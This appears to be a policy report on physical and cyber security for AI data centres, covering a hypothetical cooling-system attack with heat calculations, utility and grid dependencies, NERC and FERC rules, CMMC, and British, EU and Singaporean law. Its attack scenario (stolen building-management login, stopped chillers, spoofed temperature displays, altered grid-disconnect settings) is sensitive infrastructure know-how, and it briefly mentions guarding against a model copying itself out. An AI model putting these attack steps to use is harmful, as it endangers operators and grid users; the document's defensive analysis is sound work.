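A chiller can run for 20 years or more, and its controller may be nearly as old, whereas an office laptop lasts perhaps four years and gets security fixes every month. Updating the controller can mean stopping the chiller, so operators wait for a planned shutdown or skip the update. Many controllers also carry out any correctly formatted command they receive, because older building-control protocols have no way to check who sent it. Manufacturers and maintenance firms often keep remote access to the equipment, since one specialist may look after hundreds of sites.

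Failures in operational technology (OT) can cause physical damage. Staff can restore files from a backup after an attack on an office network, but a burnt-out compressor has to be replaced, and a large transformer can take years to arrive. In CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, Jeffrey Knight of the security company InfraShield points to the 2021 fire that destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg. A cyberattack did not cause the fire, but Knight notes that fire protection and cooling now run through connected systems that people can reach remotely.

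### A cooling attack, step by step

Suppose the chillers on the invented campus cool a loop of liquid that carries heat away from racks of 120 kilowatts each. An attacker logs in to the building-management system with a stolen password, orders the chillers to stop and freezes the temperatures on the operators' screens at normal values. (Stuxnet hid its sabotage in a similar way.) The pumps keep running, but nothing removes heat from the liquid. If each rack's share of the loop holds 200 litres of water, the water warms by

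120 kW ÷ (200 kg × 4.19 kJ per kg per °C) ≈ 0.14 °C per second,

or 8.6 °C a minute. Water that started at 30 °C passes 50 °C in less than two and a half minutes. The accelerators slow down to protect themselves and then switch off. The training run stops, and can resume from its last checkpoint only when the cooling is back.

Several devices could interrupt this sequence without relying on the building-management system.

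| Device | What it does | What the attacker can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off circuit inside each chip | Switches the chip off before it is badly damaged | An outage |
| Temperature switch wired directly to a standby chiller | Starts the chiller whatever the software orders | An outage, if the standby chiller is broken or slow to start |
| Separate thermometers with their own alarm | Show staff the true temperature | Whatever happens before staff react |
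| Hand switch in the plant room | Disconnects remote control | Whatever happens before someone gets there |

The chip's cut-off would probably prevent most of the damage to the accelerators, but only the temperature switch is fast enough to keep the site running. Even then, a large chiller can take several minutes to start, which is longer than the loop can go without cooling. A tank of cold water could provide cooling until the chiller starts. If the water can warm by 10 °C, 500 cubic metres could cool a 10-megawatt hall for about 35 minutes, provided the attacker can't stop the pumps.

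These devices have to be independent in practice as well as in the design drawings. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. A simple switch with no network connection is harder to attack because nobody can reprogram it remotely.

Protection against overheating doesn't cover every dangerous command. An attacker could make the coolant so cold that moisture from the air condenses on the electronics, or repeatedly start and stop the compressors until they wear out. A baseline should therefore require engineers to list the physical states that would damage the site or shut it down and, for each one, to name a device that prevents it without taking commands from the network.

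Knight also recommends putting building management, generators, batteries and the grid connection in separate network zones, with one-way links that let readings out but no commands in. Such a link would have stopped this attack at the login, but it would also stop the maintenance firm from fixing faults remotely, so someone able to repair a chiller would have to be nearby.

### What the operator controls and what it depends on

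The operator controls the chillers, batteries and backup generators, either directly or through its contract with the landlord. It also depends on the grid, the substation and the town's water supply, but as one customer among many, it can't tell the utilities how to secure their systems.

A data-centre standard can't bind those utilities either, but other rules cover some of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including a cybersecurity series called CIP. NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In March 2026 FERC approved a tighter standard for the grid's lower-risk computer systems, which requires better protection for remote users' passwords and ways to detect intruders, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen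 Reliability of American Power Grid*. Water companies face weaker rules. Federal law requires all but the smallest to assess their cyber risks, but in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement for states to inspect water companies' cybersecurity after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

A standard can, however, require the operator to survive the loss of a utility. It would need to specify how long the loss lasts, how much warning the operator gets and whether power and water fail together. It should specify that they fail together, because Volt Typhoon has broken into both power and water utilities.

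### Aliquippa and later attacks on controllers

The best-known attack on an American water controller took place in November 2023 at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on defending AI infrastructure, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, calling themselves CyberAv3ngers, broke into a Unitronics controller. They defaced its screen and forced staff to run the system by hand. CISA said at the time that the hackers had probably exploited poor password security and the controller's exposure to the internet.

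The attack on Aliquippa's water system was crude, and customers kept their water. But the hackers seem to have chosen Aliquippa only because its controller came from an Israeli company, and a data centre could lose its water for a reason just as unrelated to its own business. Manual operation worked in Aliquippa because water pressure changes slowly enough for a person to manage, but staff at an AI data centre would have minutes at most to take over the cooling by hand.

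The American Security Project reports that Iran-linked hackers kept targeting such controllers until at least April 2026, when NERC confirmed it was monitoring the grid for renewed threats of this kind. It adds that most water systems serving large groups of data centres are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff and outdated control software.

In a similar intrusion in December 2025, hackers whom CyberScoop links to the Russian group Sandworm compromised firewalls, communications gateways and remote control units at Polish substations and small energy sites. The electricity stayed on. Both attacks show that hackers can reach the equipment that controls pumps and breakers, but they aren't evidence that hackers can keep a utility out of service for days.

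### Reserves, second supplies and contracts

An operator can prepare for the loss of a utility by storing what it needs, buying from a second supplier or negotiating better terms with its current one.

| Measure | Main advantage | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reserves | Need nobody else's help | An outage longer than the reserves last; tampering with the generators' controls |
| Duplicate supply | Can last indefinitely | An intruder in a control centre or treatment plant that both supplies share |
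| Contract terms | Cheap; can give early warning and priority in repairs | Any attack that leaves the supplier unable to deliver |

Backup fuel and water for a large site take up a lot of space. Diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 650,000 litres a day, and two days' supply would fill around 40 road tankers. In a regional blackout, hospitals would compete for the same deliveries. Water can be even harder to store. The American Security Project says that larger facilities draw as much as 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, so three days' supply would fill about 23 Olympic swimming pools. Some sites avoid the problem with sealed cooling loops that lose little water, though these often use more electricity.

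But the operator doesn't have to keep everything running. A training run can write a checkpoint on battery power and stop. If the site then runs only its storage, security systems and most important services, and these use a tenth of its normal power, fuel that would normally last two days lasts 20. A baseline could require every site to be able to stop safely, and require only some, such as those that serve hospitals or governments, to keep running for a stated number of days.

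If two power lines each fail independently for 10 hours a year, both will be down together for only about 41 seconds a year on average. But if one control centre operates the breakers on both lines, an intruder there can open them all. The data centre operator therefore needs to ask who controls each line as well as where it runs.

Contracts can give a data-centre operator early warning, but they can also work against it. On 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, warned large customers that it might tell them to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. It didn't need to, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), a regional reliability body. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new proposals from six grid operators on how large customers get service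 and how often the grid may curtail them. If an attacker waited for a grid emergency, the generators might already have used half their fuel. Data centres should probably keep a minimum fuel reserve that they don't burn to help the grid.

The best first requirement seems to be reserves large enough for a safe shutdown and a few days of essential work. A second supply is worth the money only if it is separate from the first all the way back to its control room.

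### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work.

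No cybersecurity standard could have stopped the drones. Fuel tanks, generators and chillers give little protection against a drone attack because they usually stand outdoors next to the building. Governments are responsible for air defence, and the operator's main decisions are where to build and where else its computing work can run. The strikes hit two countries on the same day, so a backup site in a neighbouring country might have been lost too.

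A standard can still limit the consequences. It could require operators to practise moving essential services to a distant region, and to keep the encryption keys for stored weights off site so that anyone who collects disks from the wreckage can't read them. But the distant site needs its own copy of the model, which gives thieves another place to steal it.

### When the data centre disturbs the grid

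A compromised data centre is also a danger to the grid, whose operators have to match generation to demand from second to second. Attackers could use the job scheduler to stop all training jobs at once and restart them together, the management network to shut down the servers, or the operational technology (OT) to switch the site to battery power. The American Security Project warns that such methods could raise or cut a single facility's demand by more than 100 megawatts, possibly causing failures to spread through the local grid.

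There seems to be no public case of anyone doing this deliberately, but data centres in northern Virginia produced a much larger drop by accident. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire came loose on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's protection cleared the fault within two or three cycles of the current, at most a twentieth of a second, then reconnected the line several times in case the fault had gone. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion, that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to switch.

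PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent, although the preliminary figures are slightly inconsistent. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. The event did no serious harm to the grid, but PJM called it the largest of its kind it had experienced. The chair of its operating committee said that the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

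A similar event in July 2024 removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC found that the customers' own equipment disconnected all of it, following the customers' settings, according to POWER Magazine. Some backup systems count voltage dips and disconnect from the grid after a set number, such as three in a minute. An attacker who changed that number to one at many sites could make the next routine fault cause a mass disconnection.

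A swing of 100 megawatts would have been only 0.1 per cent of PJM's load that morning, and an attacker would need 38 such sites to match an event that the grid survived. Shared firmware or scheduling software could give an attacker control of many sites at once. A single site could do more harm if it were on a weak local network, or if it switched its load repeatedly in time with the grid's natural oscillations so that the swings grew. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that power swings from AI can "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

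The best defence is probably a limit on how fast the site's demand on the grid can change, built into power equipment that the scheduler and management network can't adjust. Batteries can absorb the difference between that demand and the power the site is using. Only staff on site should be able to change the settings that disconnect the site from the grid.

### What NERC requires of large loads

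NERC is mainly concerned with accidents. In its *Level 2* alert of September 2025, it asked grid companies how they handled large customers, and most turned out to lack adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it sent grid companies a more urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". These include collecting data on how quickly each data centre's demand can change, testing new sites before they go into service and installing fault recorders. The companies had to report back by 3 August but face no penalty for failing to act.

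One of the seven actions is for grid controllers to set up communications with data centres and send them instructions by voice, remote-control system or other means. This should help in an emergency, but it creates another route into the site. An attacker could cause disruption by forging an instruction to cut demand, so the data centre needs a way to confirm who sent it.

In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first binding standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The three draft standards listed by NERC (2026) cover connection studies and modelling data, operational data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they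 had passed their final ballot by mid-October. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

The proposals would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The combined demand of five 40-megawatt sites running the same software could therefore swing by 200 megawatts without any of the sites coming under the rules. NERC's first version, in April, set lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026).

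This first set also leaves out ride-through, meaning how long a site must stay connected during a disturbance. Ride-through was the problem in Virginia. Wharton expects a NERC standard on it in 2027. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that Texas already has a ride-through standard and that the first sites built to it are about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, a supplier with an interest in such rules.

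NERC's cybersecurity rules, the CIP standards, don't yet apply to data centres as grid customers. Each standard lists the kinds of company it covers, which in NERC's *CIP-002-8* include generator owners and reliability coordinators. A data-centre company that owns a large power plant could therefore come under the rules for the plant, but not for its server halls. The new proposals would register data-centre owners and operators with NERC for the first time, making it easier to extend CIP to them later. None of the three new drafts is a cybersecurity standard. NERC's voluntary guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), has a chapter on physical and cyber security.

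### NIST's separate work on OT

Guo and Tomlinson gave no date for NIST's companion work on the operational technology (OT) that manages power and cooling. In the meantime, operators can use SP 800-82, NIST's general guide to OT security, whose 2023 edition also covers building-management systems and door controls. It would help defend against much of the cooling attack, including the stolen login and the shared network. But it is written for factories, pipelines and buildings of every kind, so it can't include how many minutes of cooling a rack of accelerators needs or how fast a training cluster may drop its load. The companion work would be a good place to set those numbers.

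## Who can be made to comply, and how compliance is checked

Even if NIST set those numbers, a private operator could ignore them, because NIST's guidance is voluntary. A standard becomes binding when someone with power over the operator requires it. Governments can write it into purchasing contracts, laws on critical infrastructure (services whose failure would harm the whole country) or laws on AI. Customers, business partners and insurers can require it in their own contracts.

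The table applies these to four companies on the invented campus.

| Source of force | AI company | Landlord | Cooling firm | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | If it sells to the government | Mostly through its tenant's contract | Only through a chain of contracts | If it sells to the government |
| Infrastructure law | Britain and EU: in some cases; US: no | Britain (once its bill takes effect) and EU: yes; US: no | Britain: if a regulator designates it; EU: through its customers; US: no | Britain and EU: yes; US: few security rules |
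| AI law | EU: yes, for the largest models | No | No | No |
| Private contracts and insurance | Customers and insurers can insist | The AI company can insist | The landlord or the AI company can insist | Large carriers can refuse |

The cooling firm is the hardest to reach, although a login stolen from its office could stop the chillers.

### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's buying power

The main American attempt to impose security standards through purchasing is in the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems it acquires, and then to make its contractors follow it.

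The framework must deal with insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The protected assets include model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system. Power, cooling and communications links aren't on the list, but the Pentagon could add them because the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

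The strictest requirements must give the most capable AI systems protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. Protecting those computers usually involves cleared staff, approved encryption devices and rooms the government has inspected. For a commercial AI company, this would be a large step up from ordinary cloud security.

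The same section also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development and deployment, and to tailor its rules narrowly to what each contractor does. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this requirement with a memo of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect Congress will have to press the department to take the risks seriously. In June a presidential memorandum added to the pressure for speed by giving the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

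The Pentagon owed Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but neither the update nor the framework appears to have been published. *CMMC For AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points out that the law sets no deadline for the framework. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), did set deadlines for the Pentagon's own AI systems, with a security policy due within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026.

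Even a strong framework would have gaps. It would bind companies that contract with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI, so a data centre's landlord would be covered only if the AI company passed the terms on. It would also cover only systems that the Pentagon has acquired. The model a foreign state most wants to steal may be a company's newest, which is still in training and may have no connection with any military contract. Purchasing can impose standards only while both sides want to trade, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over contract terms in February 2026.

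Crowell & Moring think the Pentagon buys enough to turn its requirements into an informal standard for the wider market. That seems plausible for companies that would rather run one secure system than two, but less so if the strictest tier is very expensive.

### The Pentagon's certification scheme

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on its existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon created CMMC because contractors were not consistently following security rules already in their contracts, as its inspector general found in 2019. CMMC mostly checks compliance with existing requirements rather than adding new ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three CMMC levels.

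| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical information of this kind | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

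Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

The rollout began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Phase 2, due a year later, would have made outside assessments at Level 2 a condition of winning many contracts, but there were too few assessors. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, reports that 92 firms were authorised to carry out assessments in December 2025, while about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2. On a three-year cycle, each firm would have had to assess about 290 contractors a year, more than one every working day. Contractors had obtained only 1,074 Level 2 certificates by March 2026, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

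On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, now also named the Department of War, suspended CMMC Phase 2. In its press release *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies away. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but contracting officers may now ask only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. The government still carries out some assessments itself.

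The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, which Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) covers, but no date for resuming the outside assessments seems to be public. For now, the scheme that Section 1513 is supposed to extend therefore lacks the outside assessments that distinguished it from taking a contractor's word.

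CMMC would also need major extensions. It protects the government's information, but a commercial model's weights normally belong to the company that trained it. Its requirements focus on keeping secrets and do little to keep a site running. According to Secureframe, contractors have to document and manage their OT, but assessors only spot-check it instead of applying all 110 requirements. A data centre could therefore pass with a chiller controller that accepts commands from anyone on its network.

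CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took almost six years to reach its first phase. At that pace, a framework ordered in December 2025 would first appear in contracts in late 2031.

### Infrastructure law in Britain and the European Union

Infrastructure law can apply to an operator that sells nothing to the government. Britain is extending its 2018 network security regulations to data centres through the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The government justifies this partly by saying that 62 per cent of large British businesses rely on data-centre services.

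According to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill covers data centres with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. The definition of the service includes electricity supply, cooling and security systems, so the landlord's chillers and door locks would be in scope.

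The AI company's position is less clear because it is a tenant, and the main duties would fall on the landlord that runs the data centre. The AI company might be regulated separately as a cloud provider, and Microsoft has asked Parliament to prevent the data centre and cloud categories from overlapping. The bill would also regulate companies that manage other firms' IT and let regulators designate critical suppliers, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A regulator could designate a cooling firm that looks after dozens of large sites, but would have little reason to designate a small local one.

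The UK government was still proposing amendments to the bill on 19 October 2026, including one on understanding AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that the duties will start some time after the bill becomes law, because ministers must first write detailed regulations and codes of practice.

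Meanwhile Britain is offering an incentive. Under the Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October 2026, "strategic" data centres can get help obtaining grid power sooner if they pass five tests. One is security, which includes sharing information with the National Cyber Security Centre and meeting cyber standards stricter than the law requires. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the government has not yet decided which data centres count as strategic. Because power is the scarcest thing for a new site, the offer may influence builders more than the threat of a fine, but it gives the government less influence once a site is connected.

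The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, already covers data-centre service providers, carriers, cloud companies and energy suppliers. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large firms. They must manage their cyber risks and, after learning of a significant incident, send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Member states must set the maximum fine for the most important firms at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

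NIS2 requires a covered firm to address security in its relationships with its direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's particular weaknesses and the quality of its security practices. The landlord would have to examine the cooling firm, because it hires that firm directly, but would have no explicit duty to examine the company that provides the cooling firm's remote-support software. The directive's introductory text excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI company training models in its own building could therefore fall outside the data-centre category, whereas the British bill would include it at 10 megawatts or more.

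Singapore passed a law on 7 October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of its 70 data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The law covers physical security and recovery from fire, flood and power cuts, and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a firm's turnover in Singapore.

Electricity thresholds make sense for rules about outages, because a bigger site generally serves more people, but they are a poor guide to the risk of theft. At the 120 kilowatts per rack used in the cooling example, eight racks draw less than 1 megawatt, and one modern rack can hold a complete copy of a terabyte-sized model. A security baseline should therefore apply to any site that holds model weights of a stated class, however little power it uses.

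### Whether American data centres should be a separate sector

The United States has no equivalent law for data centres. A presidential memorandum of April 2024, NSM-22, lists 16 critical sectors and gives each a lead agency. Data centres are not among them, and the American Security Project wants to make AI data centres the 17th, with CISA as its lead agency.

It argues that nobody is responsible for the whole problem. Data centres come under different sectors depending on whom they serve, and other regulators oversee their power and water. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Companies generally don't have to report physical intrusions either, so the government can't tell how common they are. A single lead agency could collect reports, analyse new risks and coordinate the response to an attack.

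The argument against designation as a critical sector is that it would change less than its supporters suggest. The American Security Project says that lead agencies have authority to set minimum requirements, but a presidential memorandum can't create powers that Congress hasn't granted. Water has been a critical sector for years, but that didn't save the Environmental Protection Agency's inspection rule. CISA already leads the information technology and communications sectors, to which most data centres belong, so the proposal would give it a new sector heading but perhaps no new powers. A separate sector could also add another set of meetings and reports for cloud companies that run AI and ordinary computing in the same buildings.

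Designation seems worth having for coordination, provided CISA gets the staff to do it, but it doesn't replace a law that sets a baseline and gives somebody the power to inspect. The American Security Project also asks for a federal baseline, which is the more important half of its proposal.

### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to carry this risk. The duty applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe. It falls only on the AI company, so one that rents its data centre has to secure the landlord's cooperation by contract.

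A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter asks each signatory to name the attackers that it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by states. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final text lets companies define their own goal, taking into account what their models can do. They should then:

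- keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights
- encrypt stored weights and control physical access to the machines
- restrict the people and software that can reach the weights
- screen for insider threats, and guard against a model copying itself out
- have outsiders review their security, and run attack exercises

This is a sensible list for preventing theft of the model weights, but it includes little about power, cooling or anything else that keeps a site running. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, though a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

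American AI laws have mostly required disclosure. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and penalises them if they don't do what they published, but it sets no minimum level of protection.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026, none of which had become law. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice badly guarded weights, but it isn't clear that any of the three proposals would impose a legal duty to secure data centres and their suppliers.

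### Private contracts and insurance

Private contracts can require a data centre's cooling firm to meet security standards, even when a government becomes less keen to enforce them. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey of American defence contractors in summer 2026. Only 23.3 per cent of the main contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors because of the pause, and 39.5 per cent were still deciding. The survey came from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments and so has an interest in continued demand. But Secureframe reports that a missile division of L3Harris had told suppliers to prove their certification by 30 July 2026 or lose their place on its programmes.

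The weakness of relying on contracts is that an AI company may lack the bargaining power to impose security requirements on its suppliers. A cooling firm that depends on one campus will accept almost any clause, while a national carrier or an accelerator maker can hold out for its standard terms. And if the AI company doesn't care about security, nobody makes it ask for these requirements.

Insurers have a reason to care about security because they pay for some of the damage from attacks, and many require multifactor login before they will sell a policy. But they mostly cover losses caused by criminals. In 2022, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude the most serious state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies. An insurer that won't pay for sabotage by a foreign state has little reason to check whether a data centre could survive it. A payout also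 couldn't restore the secrecy of stolen model weights.

### What each kind of check can show

Somebody has to find out whether an operator does what the rule requires. The four main methods produce different evidence.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | That a named person accepts responsibility for the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Outside audit | That the controls existed, in the places the auditor looked, at the time | Changes afterwards; anything outside the agreed scope |
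| Government accreditation | That officials who may know about secret threats accept the risk | Slow or understaffed agencies; changes between inspections |
| Attack exercise | That a particular team could, or couldn't, reach its target | Routes the team didn't try or wasn't allowed to |

One American case shows how wrong self-certification can be. LOGZONE, a logistics company working for the Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). In 2024 government assessors scored it at −170. Contractors lose one, three or five points for most missing requirements, and the lowest possible score is −203. The company had received about $682,000 under its two contracts and agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the False Claims Act allegations. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor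 Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that there was no finding of liability.

The settlement also supports self-certification, since a signed claim gave the government grounds to sue. In November 2026 the government reached a $13 million settlement with the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace over missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and other alleged failures. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government didn't allege any breach. But the threat of a lawsuit works slowly. LOGZONE's score stood for more than two years, and an AI company that sells nothing to the government wouldn't be claiming public money.

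Outside auditors are harder to fool, but the company they audit usually pays them and agrees the scope. Government assessors don't have that conflict of interest. They can also use intelligence that a private auditor never sees, such as a warning about a particular supplier.

Government rules for secret facilities rely on such officials. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts those rules but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. This is practical, because no agency currently accredits private AI sites that hold no government secrets. But the most demanding AI security standard then relies on the company's own judgement for accreditation, even when the company is under pressure to start a training run.

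Attack exercises test how the parts work together. A team might take over the cooling firm's account, move into the building-management system and see whether anybody notices. Three separate audits could each miss that route. The contracts with the landlord and the cooling firm have to permit the test. Testers should not shut down real chillers, so they would normally halt before the last command or use a copy of the equipment.

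Failing an exercise is strong evidence that a site has a problem, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose each independent attempt to break in has a 10 per cent chance of working. The site will pass a single-attempt exercise 90 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting in.

It would make sense to apply stricter checks to firms with more access. A firm whose staff visit only under escort could certify itself, while one with remote access to controllers should have an outside audit. Sites that claim SL4 or above should undergo government assessment and regular attack exercises. European financial rules already require the most important banks to undergo tests modelled on real attackers at least every three years.

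### Whether compliance makes a site more secure

Security specialists often object that an organisation can comply with a standard and still be insecure. The best-known example is the retailer Target. In September 2013, auditors certified that Target met the payment-card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves began taking card data from its systems.

Supporters of that standard have replied that breached companies were not compliant. Verizon, which investigates such breaches, reported for years that none of the companies it studied had been fully compliant when they were breached. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators who know that a breach happened will look until they find a failing, and nobody searches unbreached companies as thoroughly.

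Studies that compare organisations are more useful. In 2018 Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson published *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, which compared American hospitals that had attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that hadn't. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental leaks by staff rose at first and then fell. The study found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders.

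The British government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference must arise because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the effect of the controls themselves is probably smaller.

These figures suggest that compliance with basic rules reduces ordinary breaches. The figures mainly cover attacks by criminals and mistakes by staff, and no published study seems to have measured whether any compliance scheme reduces successful operations by states. The hospital study's finding on insiders is worrying because states recruit insiders.

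An exercise that CISA described in 2023 gives some support to both sides. Its testers broke into a large infrastructure organisation with mature defences and moved between several distant sites. Staff never detected them, even when the testers tried to set off a response. But multifactor login, which is on almost every compliance list, kept the testers out of one of the most sensitive systems.

A certificate is poor evidence of safety from a capable state, but the requirements are still useful because without them the same state could use easier methods. Rules can also require results, for example by making the operator detect a test intrusion within a day or run the cooling by hand for an hour. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, similarly wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

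### What compliance costs and who can afford it

The Pentagon estimated that a CMMC assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, according to GAO. Preparing for one costs much more. Secureframe cites figures from the Small Business Administration, which advocates for small firms, of about $593,800 for a business that uses an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. If these figures are right, about two-thirds of the cost remains after the government drops the outside assessment, which is the part that shows whether the other spending worked.

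The burden of compliance depends heavily on a firm's size. A cost of $593,800 would be about 12 per cent of annual revenue for a cooling firm with sales of $5 million. For an operator with $300 million of accelerators, the same sum would be 0.2 per cent of the price of the chips, though a data centre's own compliance would cost far more than a small firm's. At a congressional hearing in November 2026, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, or about $40,000 per person. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that another witness feared losing specialist suppliers that couldn't meet the requirements.

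Heavy rules favour large operators and contractors, which can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more business. Such rules can also weaken security if only two or three cooling firms survive, because an intruder in one of them could then reach a large share of the country's data centres. The American Security Project similarly argues that overlapping regulations concentrate the market and create single points of failure.

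Reducing what small firms need to protect would be better than exempting them, which would keep them in business but leave their logins unprotected. Witnesses at the hearing proposed secure online workspaces, where suppliers could use sensitive information without building their own systems to store it. Lending a cooling firm a maintenance laptop from the operator would similarly reduce what it has to protect. The firm would then need far fewer controls of its own, and the operator would pay for most of the controls.

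Public money could help too, but the proposed sums are small. A stalled Senate bill would provide $50 million for Level 2 assessments, in grants of up to $100,000 each. That would pay for 500 full grants, but Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* cites an official count of more than 100,000 affected small businesses.

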